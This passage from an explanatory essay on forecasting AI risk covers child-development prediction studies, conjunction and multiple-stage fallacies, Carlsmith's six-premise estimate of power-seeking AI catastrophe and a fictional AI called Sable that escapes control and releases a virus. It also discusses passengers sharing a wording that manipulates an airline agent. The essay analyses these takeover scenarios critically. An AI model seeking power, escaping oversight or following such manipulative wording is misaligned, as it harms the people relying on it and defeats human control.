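Barnett's readers raised several objections. One was that there are no data about the systems that worry people most, because they don't exist yet, and that anyone who extrapolates from today's models is also assuming that future systems will resemble them. On this view, an open comparison at least makes that assumption visible. Some readers noticed that Barnett's own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", brings children to mind. He replied that he had clearly labelled it as a picture and not an argument. Others pointed out that the golden retriever is a selective choice too, because people have domesticated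 only a tiny minority of species.

Both sides are partly right about the dog. Few species have become tame, but training an AI is more like breeding an animal than catching a wild one, because developers keep the versions that behave well. A forecaster who followed Barnett's advice would therefore count the animals that people have bred for gentleness over many generations, and find out how many still attacked their owners. She would learn more from that count than from either the chimpanzee or the retriever. But none of those animals became more capable than its breeder, so she couldn't use the count to forecast what a superintelligence will do.

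People are unlikely to give up comparisons, which are an easy way to find questions. Comparing AI to the heir's situation, a developer might ask whether her tests could tell a Saint from a Sycophant, and then try to answer that with her own model. Before she lets any comparison change a forecast, she should find another that suggests the opposite, such as a puppy if the first was a tiger cub, and look for evidence about AI that favours one over the other. If she finds none, she should leave her forecast unchanged.

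## How well early childhood predicts adult life

Children are the only new minds that researchers have measured early, in large numbers, and then followed for decades. The results are relevant to forecasts about AI, even if an AI is nothing like a child, because the researchers had thousands of similar cases, plenty of time, and the chance to check the outcomes. AI forecasters rarely work under these conditions.

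### Abilities

The Copenhagen Perinatal Cohort consists of 9,125 children born at the city's university hospital between 1959 and 1961. Researchers recorded details of each pregnancy and birth, the child's growth, and the ages at which the child reached milestones such as walking and talking. In *Early life predictors of intelligence in young adulthood and middle age*, Flensborg-Madsen, Eriksen and Mortensen (2020) compared these records with the intelligence test scores of 4,697 of the children, who were tested in three groups with average ages of 19, 28 and 50.

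Everything recorded up to age three explained 22.2% to 24.3% of the variance in adult IQ. The parents' social and economic status and the child's sex accounted for 16 to 17 percentage points of that. The other measures, including head size, growth, breastfeeding and developmental milestones, added only 6 to 7.5 points.

The group tested at about age 28 had an average IQ of 102, with a standard deviation of 15.2. Predicting 102 for everyone would typically have missed by about 15 points. Predictions using all the early measurements would typically have missed by about 13 (15.2 × √(1 − 0.243) ≈ 13.2).

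Better records might have improved the prediction. The researchers didn't know the mothers' IQs or how the parents treated their children, and they expect that the mothers' IQs would have helped considerably. On the other hand, they tested their formula on the same people they had used to fit it, and with more than 20 measurements, a few will match the results by chance. In groups of over 1,000 people, this probably adds only a couple of points, but that is a good part of the 6 to 7.5.

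Testing the children directly doesn't help much at first. *A neurocomputational model of developmental trajectories of gifted children* cites research that compared early test scores with scores at age ten. For adults, *Genes Determine Stability and the Environment Determines Change in Cognitive Ability* reports on 1,237 male twins who took the same military test twice. Squaring each correlation gives the variance explained:

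| First test | Second test | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 10 years | 0.2 | 4% |
| 3½ years | 10 years | 0.3 | 9% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 0.4 | 16% |
| Early adulthood | 35 years later | 0.74 | 55% |

Infant test scores correlate weakly with later scores partly because infant tests are poor measurements. Babies can't answer questions, so researchers give them different tasks from those they give older children. A low correlation may therefore mean that the child changed or that the first test measured something else. PsyPost's *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds* describes a 2025 study of twins in Colorado, which found that the genetic and environmental influences on ability were already quite stable at age three. The researchers noted, however, that infant tests are much less reliable than later ones.

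By the age of eight, test scores usually predict adult intelligence much better. CU Boulder's *What does baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence* (2025) describes an eight-year-old's score as remarkably similar to the same person's score at 30. This is fair for large groups but can be misleading for a single child. *Instability in longitudinal childhood IQ scores of Guatemalan high SES individuals* (Mansukoski, Hogervorst and colleagues, 2019) followed 42 former pupils of an expensive private school who had taken several IQ tests between the ages of five and 17. For 59.5% of them, the highest and lowest scores were at least 15 points apart. Their average childhood score explained only 12% of the variance in their scores on a reasoning test taken between the ages of 64 and 76.

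This figure may be unusually low, because the childhood tests agreed poorly with one another and the later test lasted two minutes. The pupils were also more alike than children in general, and it is harder to predict who will come first among people with similar scores.

In one very small study, infant tests predicted later reasoning far better than they usually do. *Neurodevelopmental outcomes in adolescents born very and extremely preterm* (Turco, Caiazza and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning of teenagers born before 31 weeks of pregnancy and compared the scores with their results on infant tests. The correlations were 0.41 for tests at three months, 0.71 at 12 months and 0.76 at 18 months.

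The study included only 29 teenagers, and each correlation is based on 19 to 23 of them. With 20 people, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9. The analysis that combined all three infant tests with sex and length of pregnancy had complete data for only 17 people, and its result was not statistically significant.

Even so, we should expect a high correlation in such a group. Four of the 29 had an intellectual disability, and a few children with serious impairments can raise a correlation greatly. As an invented example, suppose that 85 of 100 children average 100 on both the infant test and the later one, while the other 15 have an impairment and average 60 on both. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the two tests correlate at only 0.2. For all 100 children, the correlation is about 0.58. The infant test is good at identifying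 the impaired children, which is useful to a doctor, but it is nearly useless for predicting which of two healthy babies will score higher on the later test.

### Character

In 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 children aged about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett and colleagues traced the survivors. Of these, 174 rated themselves on the same scales at age 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

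No characteristic showed a significant positive correlation over the 63 years. The highest correlation was 0.12, for stability of moods. A more complex model, designed to remove the raters' biases, raised this to 0.26 and gave 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the latter fell just short of statistical significance. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on strong assumptions.

People may have changed less than these numbers suggest. Each childhood rating was a single mark out of five from one teacher. At 77, people's ratings of themselves agreed only moderately with ratings from someone close to them, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.48. Participants had also been more dependable than average as children, which narrowed the range of scores. Harris and colleagues cite a study in Hawaii, covering a shorter period, that compared teachers' ratings of primary-school children with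 how those children described themselves 40 years later. The correlations were 0.29 for extraversion, 0.25 for conscientiousness and zero for neuroticism.

Early character can affect a person's life even if it doesn't last. In the full Scottish group, the children whom teachers had considered more dependable were less likely to die before the age of 66. Wright and Jackson (2022), in *Childhood temperament and adulthood personality differentially predict life outcomes*, looked for such effects among 7,081 Americans. Their measures of temperament, taken between birth and age six, came mostly from mothers. They compared these with a short personality questionnaire that the same people filled in as teenagers or adults:

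| Outcome | Variance explained by early temperament | Variance explained by later personality |
|---|---|---|
| Annual salary | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Number of substances used, from alcohol to cocaine | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Ever in jail | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Highest qualification | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 12.0% | 3.1% |

Temperament best predicted test scores and qualifications, which depend heavily on ability. These figures are not adjusted for family background, so some of the 12% may come from differences between the mothers. Early temperament barely helped predict behaviour such as drug use or crime, since explaining 2.3% of the variance makes the typical error only about 1% smaller.

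Personality measured decades closer to the outcomes didn't predict them much better. So a poor prediction doesn't necessarily mean that someone's character has changed, because whether a person goes to jail, for example, also depends on things other than their character.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

One way to improve on this is to record nearly everything about a child's circumstances. A study of thousands of families in 20 large American cities, which began with births around 2000, came close. Researchers questioned parents, teachers and the children up to the age of nine, collecting 12,942 items on each family. These included income, the parents' relationship, the neighbourhood and the child's cognitive test scores.

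In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used this information to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and "grit" (roughly, perseverance), whether the household suffered material hardship or was evicted, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. For grades, the teams could learn from 2,121 children whose results they knew. The organisers scored the predictions on children whose results the teams hadn't seen.

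The best predictions explained 19% of the variance in grades, about 20% in material hardship and about 5% in grit. Lundberg and colleagues describe predictability as low for all six outcomes. At 19%, the typical error is only a tenth smaller than it would be if everyone were predicted to get the average (√0.81 = 0.9). The low scores weren't due to simple methods, because Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, won three of the six contests by combining the predictions of several models.

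According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the winning entries were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so the teams tended to be wrong about the same children. A better analysis of the same data would probably not have made the predictions much more accurate.

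Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, thought either luck mattered a great deal or social scientists' theories were missing important variables. She told Princeton SPIA (2020), her university's school of public affairs, that it was too early to know which.

### Asking the families

To find out, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the winning model predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

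Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents. After she turned nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. No survey that ended at nine could have included this. For three other children, the interviews suggested different explanations, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the data didn't show |
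|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents took her in |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the lowest answer on the survey |

These errors were all irreducible, meaning that nobody could have avoided them with the data collected. Bella's and Charles's troubles came after the survey, the survey didn't cover Lola's helpers, and "not very close" was the most negative answer Hennessey could give about her mother. Charles's case also shows that the choice of target matters. His grades recovered as soon as his mother made him work upstairs, so his average over several years would have been much easier to predict than his grades in one bad term.

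More survey questions might have revealed Lola's neighbour. But the interviewers found no short list of questions that would have helped with most of the children, and every new question increases learning error. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 items to 1,000, a model with one term for each item and each pair of items would require estimating 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children.

The stories are convincing, perhaps more than they should be. The interviewer didn't know how the child had done at school, but the family did, and people can nearly always find a reason for something that has already happened. Some children who lose a father keep up their grades, so this one case doesn't show how much a forecaster who knew about the death should have lowered the prediction of Bella's grades. The interviews also can't show how much of the missing 81% is irreducible error and how much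 is learning error.

### Predictions from children's essays

One study found that a short essay by a child can be more informative than a long list of facts about the child's family. In 1969, researchers following British children born in a single week of 1958 asked them, at age 11, to imagine that they were 25 and write about their lives. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a language model to turn 10,511 of these essays, about 250 words each, into sets of 1,536 numbers. He added several hundred simpler measures, such as spelling mistakes and range of vocabulary, and trained statistical models to predict the children's results. He then tested the models on children whose data hadn't been used to train them.

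| Source of the prediction | Variance explained in ability at 11 | Variance explained in education reached by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 57% | 26% |
| Teacher's assessment | 62% | 29% |
| DNA | 15% | 19% |
| All three | 70% | 38% |

The first column shows that a language model can estimate a child's ability from one page of writing. It isn't a forecast, because the children took the ability tests at the same age as they wrote the essays. The second column is a forecast over 22 years, and its 38% is about twice what the Challenge teams achieved for grades over six years. Still, the typical error is only about a fifth smaller than it would be if one predicted the average for everyone.

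Wolfram presents the results as evidence against the view that lives are unpredictable, and the results for education support this. They also suggest why the Challenge went badly. Seven facts about a British child's family, such as the parents' education and the number of people per room, explained about 18% of the variance in later education, close to the Challenge's best score for grades. An essay can distinguish two children whose families match on all seven facts, which reduces irreducible error. The language model had already learned about English from other texts, so it didn't have to learn this from the 10,511 essays, which reduces learning error.

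But the two studies differ in more than the essays. Wolfram points out that the Challenge data also included test scores and a survey of teachers. The highest level of education someone reaches is also a more stable outcome to predict than one term's grades. Wolfram warns, too, that the school careers of people born in 1958 may not resemble those of children today.

The essays were much worse at predicting character. They explained 8% of the variance in motivation at school, 8% in disruptive behaviour and 3% in anxious or withdrawn behaviour. Teachers' assessments explained 19% of the variance in disruptive behaviour, presumably because the teachers had seen it.

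### What carries over to an AI system

The percentages don't carry over to a new kind of mind, because variance explained measures only differences between people and leaves out what is true of everyone. A newborn will almost certainly learn to walk and talk, and will probably have an adult IQ between 70 and 130. Forecasters can predict this just from knowing that the baby is human, and the Copenhagen measurements improve the forecast slightly. For a new kind of AI, nobody knows the adult range. Forecasts from METR's trends for a single year ahead differed by a factor of almost five, so a developer may not know even the average and the spread, which the Danish researchers could take for granted.

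She also has fewer cases to learn from, and they go out of date faster. Half the Copenhagen mothers smoked in late pregnancy, so the results may not apply to Danish babies born today. AI developers change their methods far more in a year than Danish parents did in a generation. If she includes models of every size to get more cases, she runs into the same problem as with the preterm babies. Early and late scores will correlate strongly because the tiny models do badly on both, but that won't help her predict which of this year's leading models will do better.

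Developers have an advantage in forecasting an AI because they can inspect all of it. The nearest human equivalent is DNA. Researchers can read it at birth, but a complete record is of little use until somebody has learned to interpret it. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, predicted the abilities of 10,000 British children from the genetic variants associated with high ability in adults. The scores explained almost none of the variance in ability in infancy and 12% by early adulthood. A model's weights are a better guide than DNA because they include everything the model has learned so far, but researchers can interpret only a small part of them.

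Being able to copy the agent is a bigger advantage. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* gives an average IQ correlation of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. The higher figure is close to the correlation between two tests of the same person. But identical twins grow up at the same time, so a parent can't watch one to learn how the other will turn out. The airline's developer can do almost exactly that by running a copy of the agent through a simulated year before the real one starts.

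With many copies of the agent, she can measure the irreducible error, which nobody can do for a child. Suppose she runs 100 copies, each through a different simulated year, and their rates of wrongful refunds have a standard deviation of 2 per thousand. Among airline agents in general, the standard deviation is 4 per thousand. If her agent is typical, 2²/4² = 25% of the variance comes from what happens during the year, and no test at the start could explain more than the remaining 75%.

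That ceiling is probably too high, because her simulated years include only the kinds of events she thought of. If real passengers start sharing a wording that gets them refunds, and no simulated passenger did, none of the 100 copies will have encountered it, much as the survey didn't cover what happened to Bella after she turned nine.

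## How much probability a detailed scenario can carry

The developer's simulated years leave out every event she didn't think of. People often try to think of more by writing a *scenario*, an ordered or dated story of how the future might go, made up of many specific events. In a scenario for the airline, a passenger might find a wording in December that makes the agent pay undeserved refunds, she posts it on Reddit while the fraud team is on holiday, thousands of people copy it, and the airline loses $2 million. Writers on AI risk have produced much longer scenarios, some ending in human extinction. Added detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less probable.

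### Multiplying the steps

The *conjunction rule* is the law that several events together are never more probable than any one of them. It holds because every future in which a passenger finds the wording and posts it is also a future in which she finds it. To get the probability of a whole story, multiply the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

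P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given that". The product shrinks quickly even when every step is likely:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |

For a ten-step story to be more likely than not, the probabilities of its steps need to average more than 93%. Dates, places and names count as steps too. If the wording is equally likely to turn up in any month, setting the story in December divides its probability by 12.

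### Why detail persuades people

People often judge a story more probable when it has more detail. In the best-known experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because it is true only if the first is.

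The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In that group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake on a similar version.

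Two of their other experiments used forecasts. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause, and estimated its probability for the following year. The figures are geometric means:

| Outcome | Who estimated it | Alone | With a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% (a California earthquake) |
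| A complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | 115 people at a forecasting congress, mostly professional analysts | 0.14% | 0.47% (a Russian invasion of Poland) |

The professionals thus gave the longer story more than three times the probability of its own ending.

The connection between the events seems to matter more than the number of details. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age referred to two different men in the survey, only 29% made the error. A scenario in which each event causes the next is therefore especially likely to mislead its readers.

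The conjunction rule doesn't tell us which of the professionals' two figures was wrong. Those who saw only the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, so 0.14% may have been too low. *Support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this happens. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

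P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. "Unpacking" a description into parts usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose a manager's support for "the agent will cost us $1 million" is 1 and her support for "it won't" is 4, which gives 20%. If a consultant then lists three ways it could happen, and their supports add up to 2, her estimate rises to 2/6, or 33%, although she has learned nothing new about the agent.

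Listing the ways something could happen raises people's estimate of its probability, whether or not their first estimate was too low. Tversky and Koehler tested this with causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Roughly nine deaths in ten are natural, so listing the causes made that estimate more accurate. But it also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, which made that one much less accurate.

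Experts are vulnerable to this too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. They raised their probability estimates for so many of the possible futures that the totals went well over 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas were normally the better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates more than those who relied on one big theory.

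A forecaster can catch this error by estimating the probability of every possibility, including "none of these", and checking that the total is 100%. She can also imagine 100 futures and count how many include each outcome. If she thinks the airline loses $1 million in 10 of them, the refund wording can't cause that loss in 15. People make far fewer conjunction errors when they think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities.

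### When splitting a claim misleads

A forecaster who distrusts long stories can easily give them too little probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages, such as "Heightened scrutiny" and "Delegate accumulation", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

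In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky named the error after this case. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the later ones take into account what the forecaster would have learned by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and passing each stage 90% of the time, and a 90% chance of being weak and passing each only 30% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. If a forecaster uses 36% for all six stages, she gets 0.2%. The correct answer is about 5.4%, roughly 25 times higher, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably a strong one. After four wins, his chance of being strong rises from 10% to 90%, and his chance of passing both of the last two stages is 74%.

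Silver's figures for the last two stages were far from what well-informed people believed when Trump reached those stages. This is stronger evidence against Silver's method than Trump's victory. The victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

Even when a forecaster estimates each stage conditionally, reluctance to give very high probabilities can mislead her. Yudkowsky points out that people's estimates tend to drift towards the middle, so anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. Suppose the airline asks whether its agent will still be running tomorrow. That depends on conditions such as electricity, working servers, a paid bill and no recall by the developer. If a cautious manager lists ten such conditions and gives each 95%, she will conclude there is about a 40% chance that the agent won't be running.

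The product is also too low if the event could happen without some of the stages. But adding other routes can make the estimate too high, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a modest-looking 7%, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. If the right figure for each was 2%, the total should have been 18%. Giving every item a moderate-looking number makes the total too low when all the items have to happen and too high when any one of them is enough.

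Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people avoid multiplying the probabilities of stages altogether. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that businesses commonly use this method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works much better for this than guessing the total directly. He also thinks that listing the steps helps people avoid overconfidence in their plans. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's use of the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He had also warned that motivated sceptics will be tempted to add stages, to which Kaufman answers that he had wanted cryonics to work.

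The website example is easier than most forecasts, though. A business can count how many people who reached the payment page went on to pay, so its figure for that stage is already conditional on the earlier ones. Forecasters have no such count for the fifth stage of an AI catastrophe, because they can't observe cases in which the first four happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to do this for AI is by Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that he first made public in April 2021. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do. He calls them APS systems. His argument is about what happens by 2070, and he estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

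| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use do seek power in such ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
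| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who finds each premise fairly plausible may think the conclusion is fairly plausible too. The premises have an average probability of 64%, but the probability that all six are true is only 5%. Writing down the numbers therefore protects against the error that Tversky and Kahneman found.

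Carlsmith took some precautions against the opposite error. He acknowledges that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, such as if someone releases a dangerous system by accident, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, since he already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

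Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that Carlsmith's 5% is much too low. He says that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will drift towards 50% for each, which gives n steps a combined probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimates for the three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

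The danger he describes is real, but it can't account for most of the gap between 5% and 77%. When Soares estimated all six premises, he got about 69%, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by only eight points. The two men mainly disagree about the facts. Soares thinks making such systems safe is very hard and that people will respond badly, while Carlsmith gives substantial weight to more hopeful possibilities on both questions. Soares himself says so large a gap implies substantial disagreement of this kind.

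Soares's stronger objection is about correlation. He thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, has some sympathy with this and had been considering a higher figure for the fifth premise. Raising that figure alone from 40% to 80% would double the product to about 10%. He is less willing to link the other premises. For instance, how hard it is to make AI safe seems to him mostly unrelated to how soon it arrives.

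Soares also asks why only catastrophe should be treated as needing a series of conditions to hold. One could instead say that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies, correctly, that people might survive without all three. His own 5% is a lower bound for the same reason, since catastrophe might happen without all of his conditions. A forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival still has to decide how to divide the remaining 72.5% between them.

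In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had already warned that low and high estimates for the premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

Readers who use Carlsmith's table can test whether their later estimates are really conditional on the earlier premises by imagining that it is 2035 and the first two premises have come true, then asking how worried they would be. Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 10% at that point (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). Readers who would say 30% have set their later estimates too low and have reason to raise them now.

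### One story and the outcomes it illustrates

Carlsmith's premises are broad and leave open what an AI would do. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a detailed story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, gets people to work for it and releases an engineered virus, and nobody survives. By the conjunction rule, the chance that events will follow this course is practically zero.

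That is no objection to the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as one way it could happen and claim to be able to predict only the ending. As in chess, the ending can be far more probable than any particular way of reaching it, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of every story that leads to it, including those nobody has written.

For the same reason, the story adds very little evidence for its ending. Somebody could write an equally detailed story in which Sable's developer notices the escape and switches Sable off. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Reading about Sable should change the mind of someone who thought an AI without a body couldn't harm anyone, but someone who already thought it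 possible learns almost nothing about how likely it is. The same distinction applies to dated scenarios such as *AI 2027*, although they also contain claims that people can check.

A set of stories can be more informative than any one of them if they all depend on the same step. Critics of the book object that its story relies on a sudden leap in ability, with no serious warning from a weaker system beforehand. If every plausible story of extinction needs such a leap, and the leap has a 30% chance of happening, then the probability of extinction is at most 30%, however many stories there are.

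Carlsmith looked for shared steps of this kind in his exchange with Soares. He noticed that stories in which one AI overpowers everybody often use nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking, and that without these "the stories get harder to tell". But he added that the largest category may be the ways nobody can currently think of. This is a fair reply to critics who refute the stories one at a time, because people can't list all the options of a more capable opponent. It also makes the claim very hard to test, because refuting any number of stories wouldn't count against it.

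The two also disagree about warnings. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, there would be an extreme backlash, with research bans and close international cooperation. Soares expects no such partial disaster, because he thinks few systems would be strong enough to cause one but too weak to cause a complete one. He adds that Covid-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet governments still hadn't banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the Covid example fairly compelling but points to nuclear power, which some countries cut back after much smaller accidents. Since there are precedents on both sides, a forecaster has little reason to put the chance of an adequate response close to 0% or 100%.

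### Whether to give a number at all

An estimate that moves from 1% to 10% with its author's mood may not deserve to be called a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers count similar past cases, but there are none of human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events this rare. They added that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which one expert's hunch doesn't provide.

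The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a powerful AI system for a year would do 1 unit of harm and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 50 units. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, the expected benefit of delaying is 0.5 × p × 50 = 25p, which exceeds the harm when p is above 4%. A government that considers only these harms and decides against the delay is acting as if p were below 4%, even if it refuses to name a number.

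This reply is correct, but the decision shows only whether the government's probability is above or below 4%, and it gives no reason to trust the judgement behind that probability. Carlsmith has a more modest reason for giving figures. He doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a real forecast, and he asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. But he thinks numbers communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and make it easier for other people to see where they disagree with him. His exchange with Soares supports this, because they could see from their figures which premises to argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a government that treats 5% as a measurement, and much weaker against two people using 5% to find out why they disagree.

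Some philosophers take a third position, that a person's *credence*, or degree of belief, can be a range. On this view, her evidence may rule out 0.01% and 99% without favouring 5% over 15%, so she holds a set of probabilities, say everything from 2% to 30%. She should prefer one action to another if it does better under every probability in the set. If it does better under some and worse under others, she has to decide on grounds other than the risk estimate.

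| Measure | Cost | Reduction in risk | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Verdict for a range of 2% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety tests | 0.05 | One tenth | 1% | Do it |
| One-year delay | 1 | One half | 4% | The range doesn't settle it |
| Permanent ban | 20 | All of it | 40% | Don't do it |

The range is enough to settle two of the three decisions without anyone having to defend an exact figure, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. More research would help if it moved the range enough to settle the question of the delay, for example to between 5% and 33%. A move to between 2.5% and 31% would make no difference.

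People who object that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number are partly right, since nobody could say why it starts at 2% rather than 1.5%. But that difference matters only for a measure whose threshold lies between those two values. Others suggest averaging the range, which gives 16% if every value counts equally. Averaging would mean claiming to know how much weight each value deserves, and the person chose a range because she didn't know that.

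### How to read a scenario

A reader can use the following steps to turn somebody's scenario into an estimate. The example is the airline story, with invented numbers.

1. State the conclusion that matters and list every claim in the story. The airline cares whether wrongful refunds will cost it over $1 million this year. The story claims that a passenger finds a wording that works, that it happens in December, that she posts it on Reddit, that the fraud team is on holiday, that thousands of people copy it, and that the loss is $2 million.

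2. Mark the claims that the conclusion needs, and make them as broad as it allows. December, Reddit and the holiday can go. What remains is that some wording reliably gets undeserved refunds, that many people learn of it, and that the airline fails to stop them before the loss reaches $1 million.

3. Estimate each remaining claim as if the earlier ones had already come true. The reader might give 50% to the wording, 40% to its spreading and 25% to the airline's reacting too slowly, which makes 5%. For the last figure, she should picture a company that has already missed the problem long enough for the wording to spread. If that makes her think its monitoring is poor, 25% may be too low.

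4. Add the other routes to the same conclusion. A faulty update might make the agent too generous with everybody (3%), or an employee might enter the wrong refund limit (2%). If these rarely happen in the same year as the refund wording, the total is about 10%. She should also describe the main ways in which the airline avoids the loss and estimate those separately. If they come to only 60%, she has to find out where the other 30% belongs.

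5. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest figures she could defend, and report the range. With 30%, 25% and 15% for the three claims and 1% for each of the other routes, the total is about 3%. With 70%, 60% and 40%, and 6% and 4% for the other routes, it is about 25%. If a $50 limit on refunds would be worth its cost at any risk above 2%, the airline should introduce it. If hiring a night shift to check refunds would be worthwhile only above 15%, this estimate can't settle the question.

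## How dated AI scenarios and forecasts have fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates and figures for its events, so its predictions can be checked, unlike those of most scenarios about powerful AI. Its authors have graded their predictions for the first year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario became famous, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, said he had read it.

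### What AI 2027 predicted

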